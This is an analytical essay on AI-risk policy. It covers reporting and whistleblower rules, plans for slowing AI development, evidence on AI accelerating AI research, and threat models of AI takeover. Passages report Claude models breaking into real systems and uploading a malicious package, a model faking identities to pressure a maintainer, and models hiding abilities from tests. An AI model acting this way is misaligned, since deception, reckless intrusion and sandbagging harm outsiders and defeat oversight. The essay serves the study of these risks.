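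Winter and Bullock's first priority is getting information from AI companies. Transparency rules require companies to publish it so that outside researchers can check it. Reporting rules require companies to send it to a government agency, which can also receive trade secrets and security details. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require publication. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that, according to Winter and Bullock, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would add independent auditors later, to check each company's safety plan and whether the company followed it.

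Employees may also know of dangers that involve no lawbreaking. California already protects workers who report lawbreaking, but SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing those risks. An engineer who came across the same danger by chance might have no protection. When Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, a bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would have covered anyone who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety. Such a law could help reveal a dangerous training run or a chief executive's plot, but it would do little about a foreign army or employers who openly replace their workers.

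Winter and Bullock also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, a legal mandate and more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times as much funding. Winter and Bullock favour flexible definitions, so that a regulator can change which models a law covers without waiting for a new law. Earlier drafts of California's SB 1047 allowed this, but legislators later fixed the cost threshold in the bill, probably to reassure start-ups. Flexible definitions therefore meet political resistance, because companies can't be sure that a rule will continue to exempt them.

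Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such preparation, and that a measure would be worthwhile even with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Whether it would be depends on how much it achieves if it works. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $50 to each American at $10 million a life, or about $16.5 billion in total. This is far more than a reporting system or an audit team should cost, but it still limits how much money governments should spend, and political capital is even more limited.

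They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish opponents. They cite the US Department of War, which they say appears to have abused such powers to punish Anthropic for its positions in a contract negotiation. Leaving these powers out makes a seizure of power less likely. But if a fast takeover began, officials might learn about it from the new reporting system and have no authority to stop it.

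### A playbook and four plans

Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* proposes a set of "plays" instead of a single plan. Karnofsky believes people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort, so each play can improve the odds by itself. A plan is necessary when doing nothing means certain failure, as it does for someone who wants to start a company.

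Karnofsky's four plays are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and better information security. Even a vague, voluntary standard could help, because companies that refused to sign it might find it harder to attract staff and customers, and governments often copy schemes that already work. The careful company is the riskiest play, since it could speed up the AI race, and he admits that outsiders can't reliably tell whether its leaders deserve trust. He also discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic and owns a significant share of the company.

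How much the playbook helps depends on how bad the situation is to begin with. If each of the four plays multiplied the odds of survival by 1.5, a 50 per cent chance of survival would rise to about 84 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance only to about 5 per cent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would still want a plan that changes the whole situation. The playbook also addresses only misaligned AI, so it offers little to someone who fears a coup by people with obedient AI.

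*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) starts from how much political will exists. Strong international cooperation might give researchers ten years to work on safety, the US government acting alone might give them one to three years, and a leading company's own head start might give them two to nine months. In the worst cases, a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power. The right action therefore depends on which of these situations people are in.

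In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turned this into a detailed scenario that recommends Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the team's estimates. One team member, Eli Lifland, estimated the chances of avoiding a takeover, and he has little confidence in the exact figures. The chances of each plan happening are given as the range of five authors' estimates.

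| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together and verify it | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's projects and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

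The team also considered Plan S, an indefinite halt. One member has said in AI Futures Project's online discussion that Plan S might be even better than Plan A.

On these figures, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D, the most likely plan, to Plan A, the best one, would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 4.7 points. Raising Plan D's chance of success from 25 to 35 per cent would add 2.5 to 5 points, depending on which author is right about how likely Plan D is. Neither option is clearly better, so it makes sense for some people to negotiate with governments while others work on safety inside the companies.

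Marsh looks for early steps that would help under all four plans. Besides a chip registry, Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress that would investigate AGI for two years and could compel company leaders to testify. Marsh also wants officials to start planning a narrow deal with China, in which each side would reveal its progress and let the other check its large data centres. Neither step would commit the United States to slowing down.

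The real world may not match any of the plans. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why, given how unpopular the AI companies are, the American government never takes them over in the scenario. A takeover could give the state the power to make a deal with China, but it would also put the most capable AI under the control of a few officials. A government that had prepared only for Plans A to D might have no safeguards ready for this.

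### Waiting for evidence

Preparation keeps options open only if people have time to use them. Take the earlier example of an action that halves a 20 per cent risk but reduces the future's value by 1 per cent. For someone with 30 per cent credence in the threat, acting now is worth about 2 points, the expected 3-point fall in risk minus the 1-point loss. Waiting avoids that loss if the threat turns out to be false, but if the threat is real, waiting helps only if a clear warning comes early enough. If the chance of such a warning is w, and acting on it brings a net gain of 9 points, waiting is worth about 0.3 × 9 × w, or 2.7w points. That is better than acting now only if w is above about 74 per cent.

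Such a warning is conceivable for gradual disempowerment, if people can agree on what the signs mean, but hard to believe in for a takeover that lasts days. Suppose that Winter and Bullock's measures raised the chance of a timely warning from 20 to 60 per cent. Waiting would then be worth 1.6 points instead of 0.5, which is still less than the 2 points from acting now. For someone whose credence is 12 per cent, acting now is worth only 0.2 points, and waiting is better whenever the chance of a timely warning, w, exceeds about 19 per cent. Radical optionality is therefore a good strategy for people who doubt the fast takeover, but people who take it more seriously have reason to want restrictions sooner.

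A pause secured by an agreement can last only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had strained it. The post also reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country could hide 1.5 per cent of its chips from inspectors and use them to gain a decisive military advantage in somewhat over ten years. Even a successful pause would have to produce results before then.

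An *if-then rule* is meant to avoid the choice between acting now and waiting. Legislators agree in advance on a restriction that takes effect only when a stated event occurs. The time this gives officials to respond depends on the trigger and on how fast the dangerous ability grows. If officials can measure the ability on a simple scale and set the trigger at an eighth of the dangerous level, the ability has to double three times to reach that level. That gives them a year if it doubles every four months, but only three weeks if it doubles every week, the pace of the fast takeover in the LessWrong thread.

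Even a year may be too short, since the White House was 15 months late with a DNA screening policy that few people opposed. Winter and Bullock add that institutions often misjudge exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off or fall, but it continued at roughly 25 per cent a year.

An earlier trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms, and each false alarm makes officials less willing to act on the next alarm. The law could save time by making the response automatic, requiring a company to stop training as soon as its model failed a test and to restart only with a regulator's permission. Somebody would still have to run the right test and report the result honestly, and a model that recognised the test could hide its ability. Under the voluntary standard Karnofsky imagines, a company could announce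 that it no longer followed the rule.

### Policies acceptable to everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values can accept. Most such policies gather information or strengthen defences, and few would stop a determined developer. In the earlier table, if the chance of surviving a fast takeover is 60% when nothing is done, preparation raises it by 5 points and a pause raises it by 20. Adopting only the policies that everyone accepts could therefore mean giving up most of the available protection against a fast takeover.

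The condition also favours not legislating. Reasonable people can object to a restriction on AI, but others can just as reasonably object to a risk that companies impose on them. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, agrees that policies should help even if the risk is negligible but asks whether they should not also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their essay that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That rule is sound when people risk only their own safety, but it is much weaker when the people at risk never agreed to take part, which is why governments make drug companies test new medicines before selling them.

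The measures people will accept can also change quickly. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a treaty to ban advanced AI development, or a moratorium on building data centres, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They urged people who wanted such measures to support modest ones in the meantime. Seven months later, members of both American parties released the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which is much milder than a ban but goes well beyond reporting rules. Legislators could make better use of such a change if they had already worked out the details of stronger measures.

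Modest measures would also achieve more if Congress had already decided who may stop a training run and on what evidence. Not everyone will accept that decision, because it creates the kind of emergency power that Winter and Bullock left out. Congress could make that power less dangerous by having each stop order expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, and by requiring the order to cover the government's own AI projects as well as private ones.

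## Finding out which threat models are realistic

An official with the power to stop a training run still has to judge whether the danger is real. Finding out before acting can be very valuable.

### What it is worth to know

Suppose someone has 30 per cent credence in a threat model. If the threat is real, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. An action could halve that chance but would reduce the future's value by 5 per cent. The action is worth taking only if credence in the threat model is above about 48 per cent, so this person should not take it on present knowledge.

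| Choice | Calculation | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Act without knowing | 0.95 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.1) | 0.9215 |
| Do not act | 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.94 |
| Find out, then act only if the threat is real | 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 | 0.9565 |

Finding out raises the best available result from 0.94 to 0.9565, so it is worth 1.65 per cent of the future's value. Economists call this gain the *value of information*. Someone with 60 per cent credence would gain slightly more, 2 per cent, because they would otherwise act and might sacrifice 5 per cent of the future's value unnecessarily.

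Delay affects these two people differently. The person at 30 per cent would have done nothing anyway, so a late answer leaves them no worse off. They lose the gain from waiting only if the answer is certain to come too late, or if the research itself adds about 1.7 per cent to the risk, for example because researchers have to build riskier models. The person at 60 per cent gives up protection while they wait. Waiting is a mistake for them if the answer has more than about a 61 per cent chance of coming too late, given that the threat is real.

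Research can also give the wrong answer. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth only 0.62 per cent to the person whose credence is 30 per cent. One that is right 65 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even a positive result would raise their credence only to about 44 per cent, and they still wouldn't act. Before paying for a study, a government should therefore ask which result would change its decision.

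### What would count against each threat model

| Pathway | What people should see beforehand if it is realistic | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | AI speeds up AI research more and more, and its hardware needs fewer people to run | Progress slows for lack of chips or experiments even though AI does most of the research |
| Armed AI rivalry | One side's military AI gives it a growing lead | Rivals match each new weapon within months |
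| Gradual disempowerment | Labour's share of income falls, and officials stop catching errors in AI advice | AI does far more of the work for years while pay and influence hold steady |
| Misuse | Novices with AI succeed at dangerous laboratory work that they fail without it | Repeated trials with current models find little difference |
| Seizure of power | AI replaces soldiers and officials, and fewer people command it | Armies and ministries still cannot act without many willing people |
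| Great-power war | Better sensors make submarines and missiles easier to find | Retaliatory forces stay hidden despite better sensors |

In the 2023 thread, faul_sname asked whether an AI's failed attempt to betray people would be evidence against a later "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability that an AI's alignment does not survive. If not, faul_sname asked which observations the theory made very unlikely, and warned that the theory might be unfalsifiable if there were none.

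A failed betrayal would be evidence against a sudden one, but it would not be reassuring. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone considers three possibilities and estimates the chance of seeing a failed betrayal in the next few years under each.

| Possibility | Credence now | Chance of a visible failure | Credence after a failure | Credence after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hides its aims until it can win | 30% | 10% | 14% | 34% |
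| AI betrays people early and clumsily | 30% | 60% | 84% | 15% |
| AI does not betray people | 40% | 1% | 2% | 50% |

A failure more than halves the credence in a sudden betrayal, but raises the credence in some kind of betrayal from 60 to 98 per cent. A failure would be weaker evidence against a sudden betrayal if weak AI systems had reason to attack early, as Sotala suggested they might when they expect a stronger rival.

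People who believe in a fast AI takeover can make predictions that others can check. Two of the most useful are about how much AI speeds up AI research and how long AI will depend on human industry. Without such predictions, the theory can look unfalsifiable, because a few years without incident would hardly change the probability of a sudden betrayal.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.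 If the doubling continues at that rate, time horizons would reach a month of work by the second half of 2027 and a year of work by late 2028.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. A pseudonymous analyst allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way (ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). At the present pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

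However, the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this doesn't explain away the recent growth on much longer tasks.

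A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on work inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task length is 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months if models improved as fast at real work as on METR's tasks, but Naam finds that they have improved much more slowly.

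An experiment can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much AI helps people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

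### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR has also studied AI research inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

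The main published evidence of acceleration is an index of test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results of other analyses, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But AI cannot yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training.

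Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If the estimate is right, AI must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from better methods and more training compute. Since compute is not growing faster, methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra gets a factor of 4 to 9, then raises it to about 10 because each new method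 is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

With an estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, the same reasoning gives a factor of only about 3 before allowing for harder discoveries. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, also warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration feeds on itself.

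An *intelligence explosion* is a runaway acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better models. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident in the first link. They provide less evidence about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

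Davidson therefore sees the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. The findings make a fast takeover more credible, but people who fear gradual disempowerment or an armed rivalry also expect AI to improve quickly. Only continued acceleration without a matching rise in compute would clearly favour a fast takeover over those other threat models.

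### Whether AI can do without people

No AI can yet keep its own hardware running, because people still run the power stations, data centres and chip factories. Even Huawei, with thousands of engineers and the support of the Chinese state, makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. An AI starting without human workers would have a much harder job than Huawei.

The AI would not have to make new chips immediately, since its existing ones might last for years. It could also use payment, deception or threats to get people to maintain them, or work with a dictator, as someone suggested in the 2023 thread. But then it would depend on a human organisation that others could find and fight, and this scenario is closer to armed AI rivalry than to a fast takeover.

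Researchers could track how much AI systems depend on human workers by recording how many people it takes to keep a data centre, a power station and a chip factory running for a month. Companies already know most of these numbers. If all three fell towards zero, a sudden takeover would become much more realistic.

### A laboratory trial and four break-ins

The best experiment on biological misuse is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In a real laboratory, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

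This is good evidence that those models did not turn ordinary people into capable virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Only about nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so Hong and colleagues would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When they pooled the individual tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

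The models tested are also well over a year old. METR's time horizon has doubled about four times since the trial, although better programming may not help with laboratory work such as keeping cell cultures alive. A new trial could settle whether current models help more. It would be more useful if it also included a group with some laboratory training, because a frustrated biology student is a more likely attacker than a complete novice.

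Accidents provide some of the most informative evidence about misalignment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

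The models were trying to do the tasks people had given them, so these were not failed betrayals of the kind faul_sname asked about. The lack of concealment is only slight evidence against secret plans, because investigators are least likely to notice concealment that works. The models did real damage because they believed they were in a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly outside them.

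Bot Mutiny reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. So a current model will deceive strangers to complete a task, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry that a later one might deceive its developers. Four or five incidents can't show how common this behaviour is. Developers could learn more by reporting how many similar tests ended without a break-in.

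### What experts and forecasters expect

Where experiments are impossible, governments can ask experts, preferably in a way that makes them explain their reasoning. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

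| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, and that five still had more than a 10 per cent chance with them. They expected measures to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two fifths. This could be because concentrated power is harder to prevent, but the experts may also have imagined different measures, since the survey did not specify any.

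The survey counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. $100 billion is about a third of 1 per cent of a year's American output. The five-year limit also leaves out most of the harm that Ben fears. Many of the experts volunteered, so the survey may have attracted worried people. The experts also answered before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

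The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe is, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have few past cases to learn from. They also disagreed about whether companies that supply data and computing power should be responsible for preventing harm. More evidence could narrow the disagreement about likelihood, but the disagreement about responsibility is partly about values.

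Forecasters disagree just as much about the speed of AI progress. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

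Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

People or computers can check answers in mathematics, so Patel's main evidence has the same weakness as METR's software tasks. If AI becomes as good at choosing research directions as it is at proving theorems, that will support Patel. If AI companies automate most of their programming and progress still depends on slow experiments, that will support Erdil.

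A government can take some actions before that result is available. Suppose an intelligence explosion would have a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. An action that halved that chance but gave up 1 per cent of the future's value would be worth taking if the probability of an intelligence explosion were above about 10 per cent, so Erdil's estimate would justify it. That estimate would not justify the action that gives up 5 per cent, which someone would need to be much closer to Patel's view to accept.

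Recent forecasts have been too low more often than too high. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But forecasters can also overcorrect. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) Cotra already considered her prediction much too cautious. METR's November figure, measured on a revised set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her original prediction.

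### Evidence that would come too late

A successful AI takeover would prove that the threat was real, but too late for anyone to act on it. The same is true of a nuclear first strike, or a coup by someone whose AI forces cannot be resisted. After an engineered pandemic, people might still be able to prevent the next one, but millions would have died. A fall in labour's share of income would be evidence of gradual disempowerment, but it could also come too late to help counter it.

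Useful evidence can also arrive late because people are slow to publish it. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a warning threshold.

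METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but may already have crossed the automated R&D threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is longer than METR's time horizon for AI models takes to double. Five days after publication, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

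Laws would add a longer delay. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, enough time for the length of tasks AI can complete to double five times at the current pace. If Congress passed the act today, models that now complete 27-hour tasks could be completing tasks of about five months by the time those measures started. To be useful, warning signs of a fast takeover therefore have to appear well before AI can do all of its own research.

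AI companies already have some of that evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, including the full METR report. Committee members could read the redacted parts in private to protect Anthropic's secrets from competitors. The subpoena would require few resources, and legislators could learn within weeks whether METR's strongest evidence supports a fast-takeover scenario.
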